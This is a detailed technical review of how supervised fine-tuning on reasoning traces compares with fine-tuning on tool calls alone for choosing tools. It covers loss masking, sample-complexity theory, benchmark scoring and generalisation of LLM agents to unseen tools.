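# Training agents to choose tools: reasoning traces versus direct imitation of tool calls in supervised fine-tuning

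## The two ways of training a model to choose tools

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model that can act as well as write text, for example by searching the web, querying a database, running code or sending an email. It acts through tools, which are pieces of software that the model requests by name. Developers usually improve a model's tool use by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on worked examples after its general training. Some datasets pair each user request with only the correct tool call. Others first give reasoning about what the user needs and which tool provides it, then the call. Researchers disagree about which kind of data better prepares a model for requests and tools that were absent from training.

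### How a tool-using agent works

A language model produces only text, so an agent needs a second program to act on what the model writes. Lambert calls this program the orchestrator in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*. It places the user's request and a list of the available tools in the model's input. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters the tool needs. The model then writes a tool call, which is structured text (often JSON) that names a tool and supplies a value, or argument, for each parameter. The orchestrator parses the call, runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a final answer. If a tool is unfamiliar, the model's only information about how to use it is its entry in the list.

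*Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (Dang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses x for the request, T for the list of tools, y for the call and r for the reasoning before it. Producing y involves two steps that can fail separately. The first is tool selection, which means choosing which tool to call, if any, and the second is filling in the arguments.

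Suppose a traveller writes: "I have 250 euros left over. How much is that in yen today?" The agent has three tools.

| Tool | Description | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| `convert_currency` | Converts a sum from one currency to another at the current rate | `amount`, `from`, `to` |
| `get_rate_history` | Returns daily exchange rates for two currencies over a past period | `base`, `quote`, `start`, `end` |
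| `estimate_transfer_fee` | Estimates what a bank charges to send money abroad | `amount`, `currency`, `country` |

All three deal with money and foreign currencies, so the topic of the request is not enough to choose between them. This case would appear in the two kinds of training data as follows.

| Part of the record | Call-only record | Trace record |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The request and the three tool entries | The same |
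| Reasoning trace | None | The user wants to know what 250 euros are worth in yen today. The rate history covers past days, and the fee estimate applies to bank transfers. `convert_currency` gives the current value. The amount is 250, from EUR to JPY. |
| Tool call | `convert_currency(amount=250, from="EUR", to="JPY")` | The same |

When a training record contains only the tool call, the model must choose the tool before it writes anything, because the tool's name comes first. If the record also includes a reasoning trace, the trace names the tool before the call begins, and the call mostly repeats what the trace contains.

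### What the model imitates

Both kinds of data are used in the same procedure, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. SFT gives the model the recorded text up to some position and adjusts its weights to make the recorded next token more probable. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability, so it is about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.11 when it is 0.9.

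Nobody runs the call during this procedure or checks whether it would have helped the user. As a result, Zhang, Dong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, token-by-token imitation penalises a call that has its arguments in a different order, even though it does the same job.

A loss mask marks which tokens count towards the loss. Tokens outside the mask stay in the input and can still influence later predictions. Tool results normally fall outside it because, as Lambert explains, the model should not learn to predict an external system. *PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss as a sum over only the tokens that the model would generate itself, with tool results kept as context. The *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025) describes a narrower mask that covers only the one response each training example targets.

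The reasoning trace is where practice differs. There are three objectives:

- Call-only training maximises log p(y | x, T). The data contain no trace, and the model learns to go straight from request and tools to the call.
- Trace training maximises log p(r, y | x, T). The model must reproduce both the trace and the call.
- Masked training maximises log p(y | x, T, r). The trace stays in the text, but only the calls and answers count towards the loss.

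The chain rule of probability ties the last two together:

log p(r, y | x, T) = log p(r | x, T) + log p(y | x, T, r)

So trace training is masked training plus a term, sometimes a large one, for imitating the reasoning. The trace in the currency example has forty words, while the call has one name and three values. If every token counts equally, most of the training goes toward reproducing the wording of the trace. Du and colleagues avoid this by averaging the loss separately over reasoning tokens and call tokens, and giving the calls their own weight.

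Masked training never directly trains the model to write a reasoning trace, but the model has to write one when the agent is running because no recorded trace is available. It relies on whatever reasoning it could do before fine-tuning. This does not necessarily put the model at a disadvantage. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) found that masked training did better than trace training on final answers.

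It also matters who wrote the trace and whether the writer already knew the correct call. Often a stronger model (the teacher) produces the examples that a smaller one (the student) learns from. Dang and colleagues gave their teacher the request, the tools and the correct call, and had it write reasoning that led to that call. Reasoning written this way, with the answer already known, is a post-hoc rationale. They then gave each trace to a model along with the request and the tools, and kept the trace only if the resulting call was acceptable. From 11,488 single-turn examples they obtained 10,830 with reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, avoids post-hoc rationales. Its masked training uses only traces that the base model wrote before any supervision and that ended in the correct decision.

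Another variant keeps the training objective but changes how the model runs. A developer can train a model on traces and then, at test time, make it write the tool call immediately. This would show whether any benefit of trace training comes from a useful change to the weights or from the text written at test time, which can serve as working space for the decision. A comparison that runs every model in the format of its own training data cannot separate these explanations. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes a halfway case, in which an algorithm deletes dispensable reasoning from recorded agent runs and the model learns from a mixture of steps with and without reasoning.

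### Where the two kinds of data came from

Reasoning and tool use began as largely separate lines of research. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined them by treating a thought as an action that adds to the model's context but doesn't affect the outside world. They prompted a large model, PaLM-540B, with a few worked examples, then with the same examples stripped of their thoughts. Thoughts helped a little on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups (27.4% against 25.7%), and much more in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores (71% against 45%, each at its best prompt). They also fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 successful runs. Of the four methods tested on these models, the one with thoughts did worst with prompting alone but best after fine-tuning. This is an early comparison of trace training with call-only training, though it involved only three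 Wikipedia actions, the same ones in training and testing. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the prompting results to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems. That criticism does not apply to the fine-tuning experiment, which used no worked examples of that kind.

Early tool datasets mostly recorded calls alone. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to decide which tools to call, when, and with what arguments, using calls inserted into ordinary text. For *Gorilla* (2023), GPT-4 wrote user requests to match 1,645 documented software functions, producing pairs of instructions and calls. But *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected 126,486 solutions from ChatGPT in which every step had a thought, a function name and parameters. *GPT4Tools* (Yang,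 Song and colleagues, 2023) also included a "thought", but this was only a fixed question about whether a tool was needed, answered yes or no, which is hardly reasoning about which tool to use. Zhang and colleagues still complained that synthetic tool data often lacked reasoning, and added that a student copying a teacher's traces may acquire only "pseudo reasoning". The ToolMind dataset of 2025 reworked several older open collections into a format with separate parts for thinking, ordinary text and tool calls.

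### Familiar and unfamiliar tools

After a model is fine-tuned on many records like the currency example, an in-toolset test uses requests that need only tools from the training data. With the same three tools, a request might be "What would 80 pounds come to in Swiss francs?", and the correct call is `convert_currency(amount=80, from="GBP", to="CHF")`.

An out-of-toolset test needs a tool that was absent from training, so that the model sees it only as an entry in the tool list. The request can stay the same, but the converter is now `fx_quote`, with the description "Prices a sum held in the first currency of a pair in units of the second" and the parameters `pair` and `notional`. The correct call becomes `fx_quote(pair="GBP/CHF", notional=80)`. A model that learned to write `convert_currency` whenever a request mentions two currencies passes the in-toolset test but fails this one. It may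 call the old converter, which no longer exists (a tool hallucination), or call `get_rate_history` because that name is familiar. A model that matches the request to the descriptions can pass both tests, so the in-toolset score alone would not distinguish the two models.

"Unseen" covers a wide range in the literature, and studies that use the word may be testing quite different things.

| What is new | What stays the same | Currency example |
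|---|---|---|
| The request | The tools | Pounds and francs in place of euros and yen |
| The tool's name | Its function and description | `convert_currency` becomes a random string |
| The tool | The general field | A tool that finds the cheapest exchange office nearby |
| The domain | Only the call format | Tools for reserving laboratory equipment |

`fx_quote` falls between the second row and the third because it has a new interface to an old function. *Hammer* (2024) reports a test of renaming alone, which replaces function and parameter names with random strings and leaves the descriptions intact. Qin and colleagues distinguish new instructions, new tools within a known category, and new categories. Yang and colleagues test on eight unseen tools that do jobs such as detecting faces and sharpening images, but their 23 training tools also process or generate images. Success on the unseen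 tools is therefore evidence about new tools in a familiar field, but little evidence about new domains. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) sorts test tools into groups of low, medium and high similarity instead of using a yes-or-no label.

*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) tests models on all four combinations of seen or unseen requests with seen or unseen tools. The most revealing combination is a request from the training data whose correct tool is new. In training, the model sees the request with no suitable tool available, or only a weak one. At test time a better tool is available, so a memorised answer is wrong.

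Studies of longer tasks often separate held-in tasks, whose types appeared in training, from held-out tasks, whose types did not. A held-out task can still use tools the model saw in training, so this division differs from the one between in-toolset and out-of-toolset tests. For the same reason, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent research, lists new tasks, new tools and new environments as separate targets.

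Sometimes the model should call no tool, as when the traveller asks the currency agent to book a hotel in Osaka. This can happen even when every available tool is familiar. Training data in which every request ends in a call don't teach the model when to refrain. To address this, Yang and colleagues mixed in ordinary conversations that needed no tool, which raised the share of fully correct responses on familiar tools from 91.6% to 94.1%. Qin and colleagues let the model call a function for giving up, and He and colleagues add a `generate_response` option to every tool list. A score for abstention should be reported alongside the score for new tools, since a model that always calls something could do well on new tools but fail every request that needs no call.

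### How studies score the choice

The strictest score is exact match, which counts a call as correct only if the tool's name and every argument match a reference. Comparing strings directly would reject harmless differences, so most scorers parse the call first. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known benchmark of this kind. BFCL's main method turns each call into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of the call's parts, and checks those parts. According to *APIGen* (2024), the check covers function names, required parameters and data types, and a separate BFCL test runs the call to see whether it works.

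For tasks with several calls, tool-set overlap allows partial credit. Ouajdi and colleagues compute an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, between the calls the agent made and those in a reference solution. If a request needs the converter and the fee estimate but the agent calls only the converter, precision is 1, recall is one half and F1 is two thirds. They also report the hallucinated-tool rate, which is the share of attempted calls to tools that do not exist, and answer completion, which is the share of tasks that end in any final answer. Completion includes wrong answers, so it does not measure accuracy.

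Task success measures whether the agent did what the user wanted, whatever sequence of tool calls it used. Qin and colleagues measure it with a pass rate, the share of instructions an agent completes within a fixed budget. ChatGPT judges completion, and it agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time. Task success is a fairer measure when several sequences of calls would work, but it is an imprecise measure of tool selection because an agent can choose badly, notice the useless result and recover.

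Benchmark totals also obscure how well a model chooses tools. BFCL combines choosing the tool, formatting the call, filling in arguments, abstaining and handling long interactions, according to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026). Some of its tasks supply only one function, so the only choice is whether to call it. *Notation Matters* (2026) uses a subset of roughly 2,040 BFCL tasks that mixes such cases with choices among several functions, requests that no function fits and multi-turn problems. Two models could get the same total on this subset even if one selects tools much better than the other.

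He and colleagues score call format and tool selection separately, and their results show how large the gap between the two can be. ToolLLaMA, the model from the ToolLLM project, produced correctly formatted calls 99.38% of the time on their test but chose the right tool 17.73% of the time. They suspect a mismatch between its training data and their tasks. The small model Llama-3.2-1B gives clearer evidence because they tested it before and after fine-tuning on their original data. Its format accuracy rose from 40.12% to 99.88%, while its selection accuracy rose from 29.02% to 31.63%. A plain average of the two scores would have risen from about 35% to about 66%, even though the choice of tool hardly improved.

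Scoring can also favour models trained to imitate tool calls directly. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason before each call named the right function in 99.2% of 240 test cases, but strict format checkers classed many of its outputs as parse failures because text came before the call. Unless a scorer removes the reasoning trace before parsing, it will mark down models that write one, even when they choose the right tool.

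## Theoretical reasons why training on reasoning could help or fail to help

### What a call leaves out

Suppose a training set contains a few hundred requests like the traveller's, each followed by a call to `convert_currency`. The calls show which tool was right but not why. The requests all name two currencies, give a sum and ask about the present. A model that chooses `convert_currency` whenever it sees two currencies fits almost every record, but it fails on "How did the euro do against the yen in March?", which needs `get_rate_history`. Training on calls alone corrects this mistake only if the data include enough such requests.

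A reasoning trace includes the intermediate decisions behind a tool call, such as whether the user wants a current value or a past one. Each decision is a smaller problem than choosing the tool, and each also arises with other tools. For example, requests for weather, share prices and train times can also concern the present or the past. A model that has learned these decisions separately might recombine them when given a new tool.

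Traces could also help by giving the model working space at test time. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. When the model writes its reasoning down, the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the text, according to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026).

### How many examples each kind of training needs

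Learning theorists call a reasoning trace a chain of thought. They measure its value by sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to get its error below a chosen level with high probability. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) set up the basic model in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. An unknown rule takes a string and appends one token to it. The rule runs L times, and the last token is the answer. One learner sees only inputs and final answers during training, while another sees the inputs and all L tokens. Both are tested on predicting the final answer.

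The number of examples needed depends on how rich the set of candidate rules is. A standard measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. Leaving aside constants and the dependence on ε, about d·L examples are enough to learn from answers alone, and about d·log L are enough with the chain. For L = 160, these are 160d and about 5d. For some sets of rules, learning from answers alone does require a number of examples proportional to d·L. For every d and L, Joshi and colleagues construct a set on which any learner with fewer than dL/2 answer-only examples is likely to be wrong at least a quarter of the time. With d = 10 and L = 160, that threshold is 800 examples.

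In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that when a learner sees the reasoning chain, the number of training examples it needs doesn't depend on the chain's length, L. Without the chain, that number can grow with L at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the set of candidate rules. Leaving out the trace could therefore greatly increase the number of examples needed or barely change it, and the theorems don't establish where choosing a tool falls in that range. If the choice takes one or two steps, including the trace can reduce the number only slightly.

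These results rest on assumptions that tool data often violate:

- One of the candidate rules produced every chain exactly, and the chain produced the answer. A post-hoc rationale reverses that order, because its writer already knew the call.
- Test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, which an out-of-toolset test deliberately changes.
- Each input has one correct answer. Hanneke and colleagues point out that this is less natural for larger output spaces, and some requests do have several acceptable calls.
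- The learner knows nothing beyond the set of candidate rules. A pretrained language model can already read tool descriptions, which may supply much of what call-only data leave out.

The learner also gets credit for a correct answer even if its chain is wrong, whereas trace training penalises errors in the chain too. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a target closer to that of trace training, counting a whole trace as wrong if it contains one wrong action. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) notes that meeting such a target is at least as hard as learning to predict a single token.

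### How informative a trace is

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a trace reveals about the rule behind it. They consider every candidate rule that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each one, they take the probability that its trace and answer both match the correct ones, and then the negative logarithm of that probability. The smallest value over all these bad rules is the chain-of-thought information, I(ε). With a finite set H of candidate rules and an allowed failure probability δ, the number of examples needed is

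m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

Without traces, ε replaces I(ε). Suppose the rule "two currencies, so convert" picks the wrong tool for 1% of requests. A model following it never considers dates, so suppose its reasoning would differ from the recorded reasoning on half of all requests. The calls contradict the bad rule in about one example in a hundred, while the traces contradict it in about one in two. If no other bad rule is harder to detect, I(ε) is ln 2, or about 0.69, while ε is 0.01, so one record with a trace is worth about 69 records without one.

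I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so in this setting traces cannot hurt, though they add nothing if they are unrelated to the answer. But the guarantee requires that some candidate rule can reproduce the traces. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which one candidate gets every answer right but no candidate gets any trace right. All candidates then do equally badly on the traces, so a learner that minimises trace error cannot tell which one is right, even though learning from answers alone would have worked. A small student imitating a much larger teacher could have a milder version of this problem, able to learn the tool calls but not the reasoning.

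The measure also extends to a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. In that case, I(ε) reflects how often the training traces expose rules that would fail on the test, and it is no longer guaranteed to be at least ε. The favourable example is a finite-state machine, which moves between states as it reads symbols. Its traces list the states, so a learner that has seen every transition can handle inputs of any length. For tools, the equivalent would be training traces that contain every kind of decision the new tool requires.

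### Recombining learned steps

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, tested whether models can combine learned facts in new ways. They trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts that link 2,000 entities through 200 relations. Two facts form a chain when the first ends at the entity where the second begins. The training set included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a chain. Models trained to give only the end point of each chain handled new chains built from the other 95% of facts but failed on chains built from the reserved 5%. Models also trained to name the middle entity were almost perfect on both.

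This is good evidence that naming an intermediate step can change what a model learns. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tools, because the test chains used only facts the model had already memorised. An unfamiliar tool is more like a new fact, which the model has to read from the tool list. The accompanying theory gives upper limits on the error, so call-only training could still work even if its limit is high.

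Other controlled tasks give mixed results. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a model trained with traces reached 92% on out-of-distribution sorting problems, compared with 18% for one trained to answer directly. On another task in the study, both kinds of training failed out of distribution, whatever template the traces followed.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse when reasoning can help a model with a task it did not see in training. For example, a model that has learned to translate English to French and French to German, but has never seen English paired with German, can translate English to German by writing the French first. They prove that the error on such a task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps, and the constant does not grow with the number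 of steps. If the steps themselves differ from those in training, the bound gains a further term for each step. This term would be small for `fx_quote` if the model has practised comparing requests with descriptions, but it could be large for a tool that calls for an unfamiliar kind of judgement.

### One trace among many

A record contains one trace, although many others would have led to the same call. The probability that a model reasons its way to call y is the sum over all of them:

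p(y | x, T) = Σ_r p(r, y | x, T)

No term in the sum is negative, so the term for the recorded trace r* cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms preserves the order:

log p(r*, y | x, T) ≤ log p(y | x, T)

Training on traces maximises the probability that the model writes the example trace followed by the correct call. This is a lower bound on the total probability of reaching the correct call, summed over all the traces the model might write. Call-only training instead raises the probability that the model writes the call straight away.

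The gap between the two sides is −log p(r* | x, T, y), which measures how unexpected the recorded wording is given the call. Suppose a model reaches the correct call 90% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 possible traces. Its loss on the call is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, but its loss on the recorded trace and call together is −ln 0.0009, or 7.0. Almost all of the larger loss is a penalty for giving probability to other wordings. Training can remove most of this penalty by making the recorded wording more likely, without improving the agent's choice of tools.

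Imitating one trace also lowers the probability of the other 999. Some of those might be easier for this student to follow, or might mention a feature of the request that matters for another tool. Training on several different traces per request would reduce this effect. Masked training avoids the penalty, but its objective, log p(y | x, T, r*), is not a lower bound of this kind. A model can assign the call a probability near 1 given the teacher's trace and still rarely generate a similar trace itself.

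### How much of the loss concerns wording

If a training record has 160 trace tokens and 20 call tokens, and the loss is a plain average over tokens with the same loss on each, the trace contributes 160/180, or 89%, of the total. If three of the call tokens name the tool, they contribute less than 2%. For the call to contribute half the total, each call token would need eight times the weight of a trace token.

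The 89% is a rough guide at best. Some of the trace tokens are themselves part of choosing the tool, such as those that rule out the rate history. Tokens also differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 55% of the tokens in one set of long mathematical traces had a loss below 0.1 before fine-tuning, and about 75% did afterwards. The highest losses were mostly on words that change the direction of the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another". If trace tokens average a loss of 0.2 and call tokens 1.0, the trace's share of the total loss falls to 62%, and if the averages are reversed, it rises to 98%.

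Li and colleagues' main experiment gives a stronger reason to distrust imitation of traces. They collected traces from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, for the same roughly 500,000 mathematical problems, and kept only those that ended in the correct answer. All four student models fitted the DeepSeek traces more closely, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss traces, but averaged lower scores on five benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged 29.5% after training on DeepSeek traces and 50.5% after training on gpt-oss traces. The DeepSeek traces often branched into alternatives without following them through, and the students learned to do the same. Removing the traces that branched most improved results. The experiment shows that a student can closely imitate reasoning that reaches correct answers and still gain much less than it would from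 another teacher's traces. It doesn't show that traces are worse than no traces, because no group was trained on answers alone.

### When the student leaves the teacher's path

During trace training, the model predicts each token from a prefix the teacher wrote, but at test time it continues from its own. If it mistakenly begins with "The user wants to know how the euro has moved", `get_rate_history` is a sensible continuation, and the training data may contain no example of recovering from that opening. Masked training does not prevent this. A call-only model has the same problem within the call, but over far fewer tokens. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of containing an error the model cannot undo, the chance of at least one such error is 2% over 20 tokens and 15% over 160. Real models can correct themselves, and most slips in wording are harmless, so these figures only illustrate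 the effect of length.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate the benefit of reasoning from this cost in a two-part bound on the model's error. The first part is the error the model would make on the last step if all the earlier steps were correct. The second is the error from following its own earlier steps. They prove that the second part can be arbitrarily large even when the first is zero and the model is close to correct everywhere. Under conditions that limit how much a small change in one step affects the next, the second part may stay bounded, grow linearly with the number of steps, or grow exponentially.

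Errors can grow exponentially when the loss measures their size, which can increase from step to step. Because a tool choice is either right or wrong, the bound by Liang and colleagues fits it better, and under that bound errors at most add up. The mismatch is therefore a reason to keep traces short, with few places to go wrong, more than a reason to avoid them. Reasoning past the lengths seen in training is also risky, and *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) analyses when training on reasoning traces leads to correct inference and when it makes reasoning unstable.

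### Where the training distribution ends

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known argument against reading too much into traces. It argues that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and fails as test problems move away from those patterns. The experiments use strings of letters and two operations, one that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and one that rotates the string by one position. Each problem applies two operations in sequence, and the trace shows the string after the first.

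Models were perfect on chains of operations they had seen. When training covered three of the four possible chains, they got the fourth entirely right only 0.01% of the time, and they never got a chain entirely right when it included an operation absent from training. Sometimes only the trace or only the answer was correct. In the test on the fourth chain, the models wrote the intermediate step correctly every time and then gave the wrong answer. In another test, which reversed the order of the two operations, every trace was wrong but every answer was right, because the order doesn't affect the result. Adding a very small share of the missing data, about 0.015%, quickly fixed the failure on unseen operations.

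For tools, this argument predicts that an agent will write a fluent comparison of the available tools and then make the wrong call. Zhao and colleagues support the argument with a theorem that the test error is at most the training error plus a sampling term and 2BΔ. Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. Once Δ passes one half, the bound exceeds B and is consistent with any result, so the theorem cannot show that a model must fail on unfamiliar tools. The theorem also applies equally to call-only training, and the main experiments vary the distance from the training data, not the presence of reasoning.

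In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, software engineer Goedecke objects that the paper he criticizes used a tiny model, with about 600,000 parameters, and a computation task that didn't require weighing options or abandoning a bad idea. The size objection is now much weaker, because the paper has since added models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion, with similar trends. The task objection matters more here, since selecting a tool means weighing options. Goedecke also notes that people reason badly outside their field, but that has no bearing on which training data work better.

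A difference in the variety of training data is a likely reason why new combinations failed here but succeeded in the two-hop experiment by Yao and colleagues. Their model learned each fact separately and saw combinations across many relations, whereas training on three chains of two operations does little to make a model treat the operations as separable. If so, a trace dataset with three tools could produce the failure that Zhao and colleagues describe, and one with thousands of tools might avoid it.

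### Predictions for familiar and unfamiliar tools

The two sides expect similar scores in the easiest case and different ones elsewhere.

| Test | If traces teach reusable decisions | If traces mostly teach wording |
|---|---|---|
| In-toolset, many records | Little difference | Little difference, or call-only training ahead |
| In-toolset, few records and choices that depend on several conditions | Trace training ahead | Call-only training ahead, because all its loss concerns the call |
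| Out-of-toolset, familiar decisions (`fx_quote`) | Trace training further ahead than in-toolset | Both lose about the same amount |
| Out-of-toolset, a new kind of decision | The advantage shrinks | Both fail, and the trace-trained model gives plausible reasons for a wrong call |

The most informative measure is how the gap between trace training and call-only training changes from familiar to unfamiliar tools. Suppose trace training scores 90% on familiar tools and 75% on unfamiliar ones, while call-only training scores 92% and 50%. Call-only training is then 2 points ahead on familiar tools but 25 points behind on unfamiliar ones, as expected if traces teach something more transferable. If call-only training instead scored 77% on unfamiliar tools, it would be 2 points ahead on both, and there would be no evidence of this benefit from traces.

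## What models trained on tool calls alone learn, tested by changing the tools

The rule "two currencies, so `convert_currency`" is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model fits its training data with a rule that fails elsewhere. A model might also favour the tool that appeared most often in training, repeat the call it learned for a similar request, or call a tool no matter what the user asks. Researchers test for these behaviours by changing the tools after training.

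A model's failure on changed tools is evidence against call-only training only if its training data contained no reasoning. In most of the studies below, the data include written thoughts or aren't described in enough detail to tell. These studies also don't train a second model on the same requests with the reasoning added or removed. They are therefore good evidence of the effects of fine-tuning on tool data, but much weaker evidence of the effects of leaving out reasoning.

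### The same request with a different tool list

He and colleagues' GenTool comes closest to a test of call-only training. It trains models to output a ranked list of the available tools, followed by a call, and the paper describes no written reasoning in the training targets.

He and colleagues started from 800 requests that each need one tool, and had GPT-4o write weaker versions of the right tools. If the user wants the best restaurants in New York and their cuisines, a weak tool might return the restaurants without the cuisines. They then built pairs of training records that share a request but have different tool lists and different right answers. In some pairs, one record offers no suitable tool, so the model should answer directly, and the other adds one. In other pairs, one record offers only the weak tool, and the other offers both it and the strong one. A model that chooses a tool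 from the request alone, without reading the list, gets at least one record in every pair wrong.

The table gives tool selection accuracy on their test, in per cent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original requests only | One record from each pair | Both records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0 | 31.6 | 61.5 | 86.3 |
| Phi-3.5-3B | 24.2 | 55.5 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3 | 18.3 | 51.0 | 80.3 |
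| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 | 48.1 | 60.5 | 90.2 |

Fine-tuning on the original requests made Mistral-7B much worse at choosing tools but improved the other three models. Adding the second record of each pair raised accuracy by 7 to 30 points. Part of that gain may come from having more records, but the pattern fits the explanation that the models had been relying on the request alone.

GenTool's gains were concentrated in requests the model had already seen. When the test repeated a training request but offered a better tool, GenTool beat the best alternative by 18.4 points if the better tool was new and by 34.1 points if it was familiar. When the request was new, the lead was only about 3 points, whether or not the tools were familiar. So the pairs mostly stopped the model from repeating a remembered answer after the tools had changed. This matters when a developer upgrades a tool that users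 already rely on, but less when both the request and the tool are new.

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models only on the records most closely related to the test, and selection accuracy was between 12% and 28%. Mistral-7B fell to 11.6%, about a quarter of its score before any fine-tuning. Many of these records pair a test request with a weak tool or no tool at all, so a model that memorised them would often choose badly on the test.

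But GenTool also shows that call-only training can do well. The researchers trained two models to write the call immediately, without the ranked list. Llama-3.1-8B still chose the right tool 83.7% of the time, compared with 48.1% after training on the original requests, and Mistral-7B reached 69.4%. Most of the improvement came from the better data, without any reasoning trace. The ranking added 6.5 points for Llama and 10.9 for Mistral. Since a ranking is a short written comparison of the tools, this modestly supports the idea that text before the call helps.

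### A preference for familiar tools

*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* describes another shortcut using an illustrative example, not a measured result. A model has two tools, `search()` and a new one, `jokes_of_the_day()`. It calls `search()`, supposedly because that tool appeared so often in training, and finds nothing useful. The jokes tool would have answered the request.

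The researchers sampled 330 questions from ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that need several tools in sequence. Each sampled question needs tools from all three similarity groups (low, medium and high), which are based on the tools' documentation. A model trained on successful solutions called the most familiar-looking tools more often than the others. A model trained with the researchers' own method, ToolMaster, called tools from the three groups about equally often.

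The training data contained reasoning before each call, and the loss covered that reasoning. So training on traces did not prevent the preference for familiar tools, and the preference can't be attributed to training on calls alone. Both versions also went through reinforcement learning after the supervised stage, which makes the source of the preference even harder to identify.

The ToolMaster paper also tested plain imitation of a teacher's successful runs, which again included reasoning. On 100 requests about films, which use tools from outside the training collection, the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 69% to 65% and that of Qwen3-8B from 79% to 70%. On ToolHop, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 16.7% to 27.4% and Qwen3-8B from 38.6% to 43.7%.

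Qwen2.5-7B's lower success rate on the film requests after fine-tuning doesn't show that it had become worse at recognising the right tool. It called 80.2% of the tools that those requests needed, up from 72.9% before fine-tuning. Unnecessary calls don't lower this figure, however, and on another benchmark the fine-tuned model made nearly twice as many calls as before, so it may have found more of the right tools by trying more of them.

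Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of weak transfer in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on requests involving 991 web services, then tested it on two benchmarks with none of the tools used in training. StableToolBench draws its tools from the same large collection as the training data, while RestBench uses the interfaces of a film database and Spotify. A request counted as a success only if the agent chose and ran the right tool at every step.

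| Agent | Tool descriptions | StableToolBench | RestBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Original | 37.4% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Original | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Before fine-tuning | Rewritten | 40.1% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Rewritten | 41.8% | 62.9% |

Fine-tuning helped a little on new tools from the familiar collection and hardly at all on RestBench, where the score rose from 54.1% to 55.0%. RestBench has only 157 requests, so that gain is one or two requests, and the true effect could be a few points in either direction. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent adapted to one collection's tools but could not transfer this to a different vocabulary. They don't say whether the fine-tuning data contained reasoning, though their prompts ask the agent for its reasons when it selects a tool.

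The lower half of the table suggests that poor tool descriptions can also cause failures on new tools. Rewriting the descriptions raised the RestBench score by 8 points with no change to the agent. One service that rates walkability had the description "Get Walk Score", and its entry for the output format had apparently been copied from a film service. The rewritten version gives the permitted values and lists unsuitable uses. An agent that fails with the original description may understand the user but lack the information to use the tool. A failure on a new tool is therefore weak evidence about the model's training unless the tool's description is adequate.

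A model can tie a habit to particular tool names even when it chooses the right tool. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained models as office assistants with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks. The system prompt told the model to ask the user before any irreversible action, and the examples followed this rule for deleting an event or sending an email. When they moved the model to an online shop, where placing an order or issuing a refund is just as irreversible, it lost much of its habit of asking. The model had linked the habit to tool names because the tool entries it saw in training did not state which actions were irreversible. Adding that information to the entries improved its behaviour on the unseen tools only a little.

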